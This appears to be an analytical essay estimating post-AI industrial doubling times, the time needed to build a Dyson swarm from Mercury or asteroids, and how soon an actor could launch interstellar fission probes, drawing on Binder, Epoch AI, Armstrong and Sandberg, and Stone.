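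These rates assume that the economy reinvests everything it produces. If people consumed half of the output, Binder's doubling time would be 20 months. The economy could double every year without people wanting twice as many goods, because most of what it makes is machinery, metal and energy for its own expansion. Binder thinks countries and companies would reinvest heavily to keep up with their rivals. An actor preparing a launch would have another reason to reinvest, since it wants the power for itself.

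### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at these rates immediately. In the small example, suppose the steelworks hold $115 million of the machines and the shops only $10 million. The shops make $20 million of machines a year, but $12.5 million of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 6% in the first year. If all the additional machines went to the shops until the mix was right, the first doubling would take nearly two years, and each later one would take one year.

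The real economy follows the same pattern. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the change industry by industry and measures growth by energy output, because everything else needs energy and energy output grows slowly. If half of all output goes to investment and construction takes six months, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If construction takes a year, the first doubling takes 5.8 years. These estimates start at full automation, so they exclude the time it takes to make robots good enough.

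Epoch AI estimated how many robots the world makes now and how fast production is growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Epoch AI does not trust the six-month figure as a trend, because humanoid numbers are growing from a tiny base and most buyers want them for research or publicity. To see how much faster production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful, it looked at wartime manufacturing. Growth in American fighter production, for example, rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase would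 make the numbers of established kinds of robot double in 10 to 16 months.

The time needed to build new factories would delay the start of growth. A car-sized plant takes six to nine months to build in China if money isn't a constraint, and more than two years in most Western countries. The supply of parts would also limit growth, especially precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current reducer output would support about 500,000 humanoid robots a year even if robot makers bought all of it. Epoch AI thinks that if demand surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

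In Binder's model, about 20 million robots are in use four years after full automation, which is broadly consistent with this. Epoch AI assumes that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly leaves out the effect of robots building robots. Its figures are therefore most useful for the first few years, when there are too few capable robots for that effect to matter much.

### What could hold growth back

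Raw materials seem likely to slow growth only slightly at first, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne, which lowers his growth rate of 0.79 a year by about 0.02. Copper becomes a bigger problem later. Once the economy is ten times larger, miners would be digging ore of about 0.15% copper. That is close to the grade at which copper stops forming separate grains and takes hundreds of times more energy to extract. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though it makes motors and transformers somewhat bigger.

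Oil is scarcer, and a fourfold increase in the stock of buildings and machines would use up most of what is left. There is enough coal to continue, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder finds that an economy that switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

A commenter on Part 1 objected that advanced computer chips could be the real bottleneck because their factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by investing more. He added that he had not studied the question in detail, and that growth could slow sharply for a while if AI needed a thousand times more computing power than he assumes. Input-output tables are a poor way to detect this kind of problem because they average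 the most advanced chip plants with much simpler ones.

Some economists expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to hold back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks "weak links" and argue that they restrain explosive growth. Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes people can learn the remaining jobs, and a shortage of specialists could limit growth sooner. But twenty times today's power use is about 380 trillion watts, roughly twelve times what the light fission launch would draw over a year, so even an economy that stopped growing at that point could probably launch something.

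The effect of regulation is harder to put in a table. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder gives a doubling time of roughly a year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". But his later, faster estimates do depend on regulation, because they assume that AI removes all regulatory delay. Binder argues that a ban in one country would push factories to another, and that the countries that allowed them would soon be far richer. His argument is weaker if only one or two governments control the advanced chips and robots, since they could agree to slow the whole process. Nobody can calculate how likely such an agreement is. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That objection seems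 right, and it applies to every doubling time given here.

### Doubling faster than once a year

Binder's one-year figure assumes production methods designed for human workers. In Part 3 he considers other methods, but only ones that companies use now or have used before. Automated firms would not need offices or payroll departments. Their machines could be cheap and short-lived, because building a machine to last 30 years is wasteful when the economy will be vastly bigger long before it wears out. Some older methods would also become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 used far more workers and much less machinery per tonne than a modern one, and cheap robots could do that work. With all these changes he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

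Construction delays matter more at these speeds. If L is the time between making a piece of equipment and putting it to work, and k is the growth rate without any delay, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = k × e^(−gL)

With k = 2 a year and a three-month delay, g is about 1.4, so the economy doubles in six months, compared with four months if there were no delay. With k = 8, the same delay lengthens the doubling time from one month to almost two and a half. Making factories four times as productive therefore makes growth only about 2.4 times as fast. The economy can't double every month unless factories can be built in weeks.

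Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up because costs fall as an industry gains experience. If robots become half as expensive to make, the growth rate doubles. In past data, costs halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies and 1 to 10 for chemicals. For the economy as a whole the figure is about three, measured against cumulative research spending instead of output. Davidson and Hadshar think the cost of robots would halve after one to five doublings of production. If industry starts at one doubling a year and its doubling time halves after every three doublings, nine doublings take about 4.2 years, and by then it doubles every six or seven weeks.

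Superintelligence might change this by designing better factories at once and then learning at the normal pace, or by learning more from each doubling. If an early jump halves the starting doubling time, the nine doublings take 2.1 years and the final doubling time is about three weeks. If AI instead needs only half as many doublings for each improvement, the nine doublings take 2.7 years, but the final doubling time is under a week. A jump would therefore bring the first launches forward more, while faster learning would matter more for whoever keeps growing afterwards. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate on human learning rates, but they allow that AI might develop nanotechnology quickly without first building a large industry.

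Slow experiments are a reason to doubt that automated industry could double in weeks. Growth that fast needs new designs, and a solar panel meant to last a year takes a year to test in ordinary conditions. Slow experiments would not lengthen Binder's one-year estimate, which involves no research.

Davidson and Hadshar use the doubling times of living things to estimate how fast replication could eventually become. In good conditions, some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so they conclude that doublings of days or weeks are plausible. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, because choosing a different animal gives a different answer. Fruit flies also eat food that other organisms have made, whereas a machine economy has to produce its own steel and chips from rock.

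### How many doublings fit on Earth

Heat also limits growth on Earth, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet, which is about 10¹⁶ watts, or about 500 times the world's present energy use (nine doublings). If the power came from fusion or fission, it would add about 20 watts of heat to every square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly five times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat, because much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that panels covering all the land on Earth would produce about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, a little over eight doublings from today. Industry in space would avoid both the heat and land limits.

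How much practice can speed up an industry depends on how many doublings it has left. Davidson and Hadshar count about 30 doublings between today's fewer than 100,000 humanoids and the 100 trillion that 5% of sunlight could power. With that much practice, their middle estimate has robots doubling every few hours. But steel, copper and electricity are already huge industries, with only about nine doublings left on Earth. At the economy-wide learning rate, they would still take six weeks or more to double when they reached the limit. A robot economy needs all three, so they would probably limit how fast it grows. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of equipment could hold growth back.

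### Three years, one year and one month

A doubling time of three years matches the current average for robot production, but robotic arms, an old and slow-growing business, raise that average a lot. Without them it would be just under two years. The average is also evidence about demand more than about what automated factories could do, because most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work. Three years is a reasonable figure for a world in which rules, scarce chips or tasks that only people can do keep robots from building many more robots. Binder's first doubling of energy output takes four to five years, but it happens only once.

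The one-year estimate has better evidence. Davidson and Hadshar reached it by one method and Binder by another, but both analyses relied on US government statistics about factories and equipment, so an error in those would affect both. The estimate assumes full automation and no new technology, which makes it cautious for an economy that has already rebuilt itself around making machines but too optimistic for the first few years.

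The one-month estimate depends on designs that nobody has built. In Part 4, Binder designs a solar power system for an economy meant to copy itself as fast as possible. The panels are thin plastic films, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and they last one year instead of 25. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night. With a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days, compared with about a year for today's panels.

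Automated industry could not double faster than about once a week, even if nothing else slowed it. Binder gets a minimum doubling time of 16 days after adding the energy and time needed to build the factories. Across his four designs, the minimum stays between about ten days and a month, even with a twelve-day delay at every step of transport.

These limits account only for energy. If energy were free but every other industry used today's methods, the economy would still need more than five months to double, and Binder says that robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to speed up than solar panels. The panels also rely on a type of solar cell that no one makes at large scale, and the batteries rely on a catalyst that has run for only hundreds of hours. Energy therefore doesn't rule out a one-month doubling time, but nobody has shown that a whole economy could achieve it. At that rate,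 the nine doublings that fit on Earth would take nine months, compared with nine years at one doubling a year and 27 years at one every three years.

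## Estimating how long a Dyson swarm takes

After about nine doublings, industry would be close to the limit of what the Earth can hold and would have around 10¹⁶ watts. That is enough to launch hundreds of light fission probes. A programme aimed at many galaxies, or a single probe with a very heavy payload, would need thousands of times more power. The extra power would have to come from space, so the window depends partly on how fast industry can grow there.

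### Why growth has to leave the Earth

About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, roughly 9,000 times the world's present energy use. Energy use would reach that level after thirteen doublings. If industry gave off as much heat as the planet now absorbs from the Sun, the Earth would eventually warm by nearly 50°C, even before any further effects on the climate. Energy use on Earth would therefore have to stop growing long before that point.

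Using the Sun's whole output would allow another 31 doublings in space.

A space industry supplied from Earth can grow only as fast as rockets deliver to it. To double on its own, it has to mine and refine raw material and make most of its own machines. Small bodies are good places to do this because their gravity is weak. Escaping Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 9 for Mercury, under 3 for the Moon and almost none for an asteroid. Collectors orbiting the Sun are also always in sunlight, which is nearly seven times as strong at Mercury's distance as at Earth's.

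Other things are harder than on Earth. Furnaces and computers in a vacuum can't lose heat to air or water, so they need large radiators. Much of industrial chemistry relies on water and carbon, which are scarce on the Moon. Spare parts might take months to arrive, so the machines would have to repair one another.

### Space industry in 2026

People have put a lot of hardware into orbit, but nearly all of it was made on Earth. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) cites a European Space Agency count of 16,910 satellites in February. SpaceX owned more than half of them. According to its prospectus, as summarised by Fortune (2026), its Starlink fleet had about 9,600 satellites at the end of March, and the company had launched more than 80% of all the mass sent to orbit each year since 2023, about 7,400 tonnes.

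SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch its million data-centre satellites. It described the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star (FCC, 2026). The FCC, the American regulator that licenses satellites, approved the constellation, called Starmind, in late November. This was the first American authorisation for data centres in space, and the regulator is reviewing other companies' proposals (David, 2026).

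According to SpaceX's *Starmind* page, each satellite would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average. A million of them would use 120 gigawatts, or about 0.6% of the world's present energy use. That power would have to double about 50 times to reach the output of a full Dyson swarm.

SpaceX may not get even that far soon. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026) reports that the company plans to launch the first satellite in late 2027, but the licence only requires one by November 2033. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says takes thousands of launches annually. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. Starship, the rocket SpaceX plans to use, has reached orbit twice. Canales used to work at Viasat, which opposed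 the licence, but the arithmetic supports his view. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, 100 gigawatts of satellites would weigh about 1.4 million tonnes, nearly 200 times what the company has launched since 2023.

SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Reuters, warned investors that orbital computing and industry on the Moon "may not achieve commercial viability". Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence about what the engineers expect.

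Several other firms are trying to put data centres in orbit. The startup Starcloud launched a powerful Nvidia chip into orbit in November 2025, and The Next Web (2026) reports that a month later it became the first company to train a language model there. Leicht (2026) adds that Starcloud plans 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing, and that Google has its own programme. He estimates that one gigawatt would take about 250 launches. At that rate, the 145 cleared launches would deliver a bit more than half a gigawatt a year. Leicht still expects orbital data centres to become attractive in the 2030s if launch costs keep falling.

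None of these satellites could make another one. SpaceX's plans for the Moon are closer to what a swarm needs. A later Fortune (2026) article describes factories that would extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and use them to build most of each satellite. Chips would still come from Earth. A mass driver, which is an electromagnetic track, would launch the finished satellites off the surface. The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania* quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as saying the company could perhaps build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in under ten years. No such factory exists, and his schedules have often slipped.

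Asteroid mining has barely begun. Firms such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars for it, but only government missions have brought asteroid samples back to Earth. The largest sample, from NASA's OSIRIS-REx, weighs about 120 grams.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known estimate of how long a swarm takes to build comes from Armstrong and Sandberg, who imagined machines dismantling Mercury and turning it into solar collectors, which would power more digging. They argue that a major government could plausibly start a small, human-run version today, at great expense, and that their model fully automates the same process.

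The estimate rests on five assumptions. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight the collectors catch reaches the planet as useful power. A tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest is used for refining or wasted. Half the planet's material can be made into collectors. The processing lag, the time between digging up material and having it work as a collector in orbit, is five years.

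Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. An iron sheet of that weight would be half a millimetre thick, which is more than a mirror needs. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame.

Under these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the material leaves in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg published graphs of the process but not its equation. A simplified equation follows from their assumptions and is useful for testing how the answer changes under different assumptions.

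Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the starting array supplies 3 billion watts of useful power. A tenth of that is 300 million watts. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, it lifts 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of this is usable and makes 134 square kilometres of collectors. Each square kilometre therefore supplies the material for 134 more every year, after a delay:

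dA/dt = k × A(t − L)

Here A is the collector area, t is time, L is the processing lag and k is 134 per year. The planet's gravity weakens as it shrinks, so lifting a kilogram takes an average of about 5.4 megajoules over the whole job instead of 9. Using that average would raise k to about 220, so a range of 130 to 220 covers most of the process. The real value of k starts at the bottom of this range and rises near the end.

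For the first five years only the starting array operates, because none of the material it has dug up has become working collectors yet. The first new collectors then speed up the digging, and after several rounds the growth becomes smooth. From that point the growth rate g follows the same formula as in an economy with construction delays, g = k × e^(−gL), where L is the lag. With k = 134 and a lag of five years, g is 0.98 a year, so the collector area doubles every eight and a half months.

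A full swarm at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which is 55 doublings from one square kilometre. The area doubles much faster than once per five-year lag, because each collector supplies enough energy to build hundreds of others during a single lag. If it doubled only once every five years, the job would take about 275 years.

| Processing lag | Doubling time once growth is smooth | Last material leaves Mercury | Last collector starts work |
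|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | about 8 months | 33 to 36 years | 38 to 41 years |
| 1 year | about 2 months | 9 to 10 years | 10 to 11 years |
| 5 weeks | 11 to 13 days | under 2 years | about 2 years |

The longer time in each pair uses k = 134 and the shorter one k = 220. With a five-year lag, the simplified equation gives a time a few years longer than the published 31 years. Measured from when the first new collectors switch on, the slower case also takes 31 years, so the difference may come from how each calculation treats the first round. About 98% of the digging happens in the last four years.

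The lag matters more than any other term in the equation. Cutting it from five years to one, with nothing else changed, saves about 30 years, while a starting array a thousand times larger would save only seven. If the collectors were only the thin film that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, with a frame of negligible weight, each would need about 500 times less material, but the job would still take about 20 years with a five-year lag.

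Armstrong and Sandberg chose a five-year lag to be cautious, and automated factories could probably be faster. At the other extreme, a five-week lag would require machines to dig up rock, refine it, build a collector from it and move it to its orbit in less than half of Mercury's 88-day year.

A swarm closer to the Sun would need less material. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) also estimates that building a swarm from Mercury's material would take decades, but with the swarm at ten times the Sun's radius, about as close as NASA's Parker Solar Probe gets. A sphere at that distance has about a seventieth of the area of one at Mercury's orbit. But a dark sheet there would heat up to about 1,250°C, which would destroy solar cells. Mirrors could stay cooler by reflecting most of the light to equipment farther out.

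### What the Mercury model leaves out

The equation includes the energy to lift material and the time to process it, but not the machines that do the work. It implies that a collector gathers enough energy in less than three days to lift the material for another collector. Growth would therefore be limited by the excavators, refineries and mass drivers, and hardly at all by energy. If space industry doubled once a year, the rate Binder estimates for an automated economy on Earth, 55 doublings would take 55 years.

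The seed array also needs a factory. At the model's 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the first square kilometre of panels would weigh about 3,900 tonnes, more than half of what SpaceX has launched since 2023. Machines could make the panels on Mercury, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, but someone would first have to land those machines there.

The model includes enough energy for refining, but it doesn't show that machines could do the refining on Mercury in a reasonable time. The energy not used for lifting comes to about 160 megajoules per kilogram of finished collector. Making steel from ore takes around 20, so there is enough for iron mirrors. Purifying silicon for solar cells takes somewhat more than 160, but a design that concentrates light with mirrors needs few cells.

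Parts that only Earth can make would be a more serious problem. A swarm of 10 billion square kilometres would be tiny compared with a full one but large enough to power a major launch programme. If every square metre needed one milligram of imported parts, the total would be 10 million tonnes, or about 1,400 times the mass SpaceX has launched since 2023. Sending chips from Earth makes sense for the first satellites built on the Moon, but a large swarm would need chips made off Earth.

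Heat is the biggest reason to doubt the 31-year estimate. Lifting all of Mercury into space takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and under the model's assumptions refining and losses use another nine times as much. If the planet's surface had to radiate that extra heat during the last four years, it would reach about 13,000°C, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. If the ground were kept at around 730°C so that the machines survived, radiating the heat would take more than 100,000 years.

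Better engineering would cut that a great deal. If refineries worked in orbit, where radiators can be as large as needed, and the mass drivers wasted only 1% of their energy, the heat left on the planet would take about 135 years to radiate away. Launching the rock while it is hot could also carry off some of the heat. Armstrong and Sandberg worried about how to cool the core during the work. Even so, 31 years to take apart the whole planet is probably too short unless almost no waste heat stays on the surface. A swarm that uses a millionth of Mercury wouldn't have this problem.

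The finished collectors would also have to avoid one another. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that a full swarm on completely random orbits would destroy itself by collisions within about a year, and *Dust to Dust* (2026) makes the same point about abandoned swarms. Working collectors could steer, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect them to have plenty of power for small corrections, but there would be a great many of them. For comparison, The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* reports that fewer than 10,000 Starlink satellites made 145,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the six months before July 2025.

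*Retaining Earth's Habitability* expresses doubt that anyone could maintain a large swarm over very long periods. That matters less for launches, which might need the swarm for only a few years. The risk of collisions also falls as the swarm gets sparser. A swarm four million times smaller than a full one, on equally random orbits, would last something like a million years before collisions destroyed it.

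### From asteroids instead

Asteroids avoid some of these problems. They have almost no gravity, and thousands of small bodies have far more surface for shedding heat than one planet. Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, thinks an actor in a hurry would use them instead of Mercury, and estimates that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years.

The public evidence for that range is thin. Stone says it comes mainly from his reworking of the Mercury model, in which he tried asteroids, orbits closer to the Sun, refining costs and various lags. He hasn't published the model, partly because he worries about spreading the idea that swarms are easier to build than people thought, so other researchers can't check its assumptions. He describes the range as his subjective opinion, and it is best treated as an informed guess.

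Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, questioned both ends of the range. Growing from a colony of a billion kilograms to Mercury's mass, about 10²³ kilograms, would take about 46 doublings, or about four years at one doubling a month. He noted that his figure ignores the problem of getting rid of heat, but suggested that machines spread over many cold asteroids might avoid it.

Kokotajlo and Stone disagree mainly about the doubling time. Kokotajlo's starting colony would have to double every five months to finish in Stone's 20 years, or every 15 months to finish in his 60. Binder's estimate of a one-year doubling time on Earth falls within that range. The four-year estimate assumes doubling every month, which nobody has shown a whole economy could do. It is a reasonable estimate of how fast a swarm could grow if everything worked, but not of how long the first builders would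 take.

Kokotajlo's colony would also be a big project. Its mass of a billion kilograms (a million tonnes) is about 135 times what SpaceX has launched since 2023. If the colony started at a thousand tonnes, it would need ten doublings to reach a million. That would add only ten months at one doubling a month, but a decade at one a year.

Asteroids could supply enough material only if the collectors are thin. The whole asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than a hundredth of Mercury's. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would weigh 57 grams per square metre, a little less than office paper. The film that Armstrong and Sandberg had in mind weighs about 8 grams per square metre, so the belt could supply a full swarm if half or more of it were suitable and the frames were light. It doesn't contain enough material for the half-millimetre version.

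Sunlight in the asteroid belt is also about 50 times weaker than at Mercury's distance, so miners would need either much larger collectors or power sent from nearer the Sun. Asteroids that pass close to the Earth would be easier places to start, though they hold much less material.

### Launches need a small part of a swarm

The estimates so far are for full swarms, but a launch programme with light payloads needs only a small fraction of one. With the losses that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, a full swarm supplies about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts of useful power. Launching a million of the 35-tonne fission probes within a year takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, or about one four-millionth of that. Since four million is about 2²², the swarm would be big enough about 22 doublings before it was complete.

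A million probes, at two per galaxy, would cover half a million galaxies. The collectors would have about 20 times the surface area of the Earth. Even at half a millimetre thick, they would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of rock, roughly the mass of an asteroid under 40 kilometres across. If Mercury's whole surface radiated at 730°C, it could shed the heat from digging and refining that much rock in about three weeks.

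| Launched within one year | Power needed | Share of a full swarm | Doublings before the swarm is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 35-tonne probe | 3 × 10¹³ W | 1 in 4 trillion | 42 |
| A million 35-tonne probes | 3 × 10¹⁹ W | 1 in 4 million | 22 |
| A million 50-tonne probes at 90% of c | 4 × 10²⁰ W | 1 in 340,000 | 18 |
| One probe with a 500-tonne payload | 5 × 10²⁰ W | 1 in 250,000 | 18 |
| Two 35-tonne probes to each of 116 million galaxies | 7 × 10²¹ W | 1 in 18,000 | 14 |
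| A thousand probes with 500-tonne payloads | 5 × 10²³ W | 1 in 250 | 8 |

The 35-tonne probes and those with 500-tonne payloads are fission probes that leave at 50% of c. The 50-tonne probes brake mostly with a magnetic sail.

In the simplified Mercury equation with a five-year lag, the swarm could power the million light probes after about 25 years, though it would take about 40 to complete. With a one-year lag it would be ready in six or seven years, and with a five-week lag in about one. If space industry doubled once a year, the launch could come 22 years before the swarm was complete. The completion date of a full swarm is therefore too late an estimate for the first launches, possibly by decades.

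Sending two light probes to every galaxy they can reach takes about 230 times the power of sending a million. An actor that could power the smaller programme would need only about eight more doublings of its power supply to run the larger one, so it could do so soon afterwards unless something stopped its industry from growing.

A fission probe with a 500-tonne payload, however, uses about two minutes of a full swarm's output. A full swarm could launch about 250,000 of these probes a year, or a million in four years. An actor that wanted to send large numbers of them would have to build nearly the whole swarm first, and would then have to deal with the waste heat and collisions that a smaller swarm avoids.

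A thousand of these heavy probes need a swarm 14 doublings larger than a million light ones do. That delays the launch by 14 years if industry doubles every year while it builds the swarm, and by a little over a year if it doubles every month. Even a 500-tonne payload would add only a short delay if growth were very fast, but slow growth would push the first large launches of heavy payloads back by decades.

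## Adding up the time to the first launch and to the many that could follow

Launching a million light fission probes within a year would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, and the world now uses about 2 × 10¹³. Reaching that level would take about 21 doublings of power use, which would take 63 years at one doubling every three years, 21 years at one a year, or 21 months at one a month.

These figures leave out the time needed to build the first capable robots, set up industry in space, and show that the launcher and the probe work. These steps don't get faster when factories multiply.

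### One launch programme at three speeds

The table adds those steps to the growth time. Only the growth row is calculated, and the other rows are rough assumptions, with longer times in the slower versions.

| Years needed | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First automation | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Growth (21 doublings) | 63 | 21 | 2 |
| Setting up industry in space | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Building and testing the launcher and probe | 10 | 5 | 2 |
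| Total after transformative AI | 88 | 34 | 7 |

Finishing first automation in two years would be very quick, because billions of people work today and Epoch AI's most optimistic figure was 5 to 10 million new humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

A direct flight takes about three and a half months to reach Mercury and 15 months to reach the middle of the asteroid belt. Learning to mine and refine there would probably take longer than the flight, because nobody has done it. The fast timeline leaves time for only one delivery and almost no room for mistakes.

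If the launcher's track were as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, with a kilogram of hardware per metre, the launcher would weigh 150 million tonnes, equal to about 8% of the steel the world makes in a year. An industry with 3 × 10¹⁹ watts could build it quickly.

Testing is harder to speed up. A fission probe braking from 50% of c at 1 g would need nearly seven months to stop, and its radio signal would take almost two more months to get back. An engine that braked at a hundredth of that rate would be much easier to keep cool, but the same test would take 71 years. A builder in a hurry would probably run the engine on a stand, skip the full flight test and launch more spares.

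Someone would also have to show that a 30-gram machine can grow into a factory. Growing to 500 tonnes requires 24 doublings, which would take two years at one doubling a month or 24 years at one a year. That test needs little power, so it could run while industry grows.

### What moves the answer most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle version, which takes 34 years.

| Change to the middle version | Effect on the 34 years |
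|---|---|
| Industry doubles every three years | 42 years longer |
| Industry doubles every month | 19 years shorter |
| The first doubling takes a year, and each one after it takes a fifth less time than the one before, down to a month | 16 years shorter |
| The target is one light probe a year | 20 years shorter |
| The target is a thousand probes with 500-tonne payloads | 14 years longer |
| Space industry starts at 1/256 of the size of Earth's | 8 years longer |
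| The actor owns a quarter of the world's industry and spends a tenth of its power on launches | 5 years longer |
| The first two doublings are as slow as in Binder's model of today's economy | 5 years longer |
| Automation or testing takes ten years instead of five | 5 years longer |

The doubling time matters most, followed by the size of the payload and programme. Growth that speeds up with experience would make the middle version much shorter, because the later doublings take almost no time. The one-month floor in that row is at the slow end of the limits for energy systems in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*.

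The row on space industry corrects an optimistic assumption in the first table, that growth would continue in space from wherever it stopped on Earth. In practice, rockets would lift a small seed. If the seed has 1/256 of the power of Earth's industry at launch, it needs eight doublings to match the power Earth's industry had then. Waiting to send a larger seed doesn't help if Earth's industry has grown by the same factor. Shipping the same share at each of eight successive doublings would cut the penalty to about five doublings.

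Each extra doubling adds three years in the slow version and one month in the fast one, so heavy payloads would delay the fast version by only 14 months. Design work could delay it much more, because it has to finish before full-scale building starts. Designing the probe would cause a delay if it took more than 29 years in the middle version or more than five years in the fast one.

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long the design would take. Epoch AI argues that forecasters have worked out how capable AI might become but have mostly ignored how hard particular technologies are to develop. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks fast-evolving AI would probably have near-light-speed spacecraft after "a year or two". Epoch AI proposes choosing one machine, such as a self-replicating probe, stating the number and thinking speed of the AI workers, and estimating how long they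 would need to develop it.

History gives only a rough idea of how long the work would take. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, and the first one did so 41 years later. If AI made such work ten times faster, it would take about four years, which would just fit into the fast version. But Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and a rocket that flies for minutes is much easier to test than a probe that flies for millions of years. The fast version's seven years are therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

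### How published dates compare

Epoch AI takes Armstrong and Sandberg's paper to mean that humanity could launch within decades, although the paper gives a timescale of millennia. These timescales are consistent because the millennia refer to when the technologies might exist, and the decades to how long construction takes once they do.

Stone expects work on a Dyson swarm to start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. In his illustrative story, it arrives in 2030. From that date, the middle version finishes its nine doublings on Earth in 2044, well inside his range. The slow version finishes in 2067 and the fast one in about 2033, both outside it. Adding his 20 to 60 years of construction puts a full swarm between 2055 and 2120, though the first launches would come much earlier.

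Stone points out that if rapid AI progress comes closer to 2060 than to 2030, there might already be a large industry on the Moon or among the asteroids. The step that takes three years in the middle version could then take almost no time, and whoever owned that industry would start well ahead.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* gives more dates, but they are recommendations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, governments first pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI is as good as the best human experts. That counts as transformative AI, so the time to cheap launches starts about five years before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

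Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the scenario, say the economy would roughly double every year even with the slowdown. If full automation were in place by 2035, industry growing at that rate would be about 30 times larger by 2040. The 21 doublings would end in 2056, and setting up in space and testing would delay the launch until about 2064. The middle version gives the same year if transformative AI arrives in 2030 and automation takes five years. Superintelligence could speed things up after 2040. In the scenario, the decision about who gets which galaxies would also come only after 2040.

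Astral Codex Ten contrasts this slower path with "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033". The line is meant to make the slower path look attractive, so it is weak evidence about dates. Still, it implies about three years from superintelligence to solar-system-scale industry, faster than the fast version here.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill says people who work on space policy don't seriously discuss rules for expansion, presumably because they think very rapid expansion is vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. The middle version puts a single light probe well within that period and a million probes just after it.

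### Competing for the Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

How many others can launch after the first actor depends on whether that actor can keep its lead. Stone divides the contest into three stages. In the Earth stage, someone might gain control of the Earth's resources through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun stage, where actors compete to capture the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm. If several powers still share that energy, they compete for other stars in the galaxy stage. Stone guesses that the long-term future is about 70% settled in the Earth stage, 30% in the Sun stage, and almost not at all in the galaxy stage.

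He plays down the galaxy stage because an actor that ignored the Sun would be easy to beat. Suppose one actor rushes a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, while another builds a swarm at home. Without a swarm, the first actor would need either an expensive rocket or a laser beam to propel the spacecraft, and the swarm builder could block the beam. The swarm builder would also reach thousands of stars sooner.

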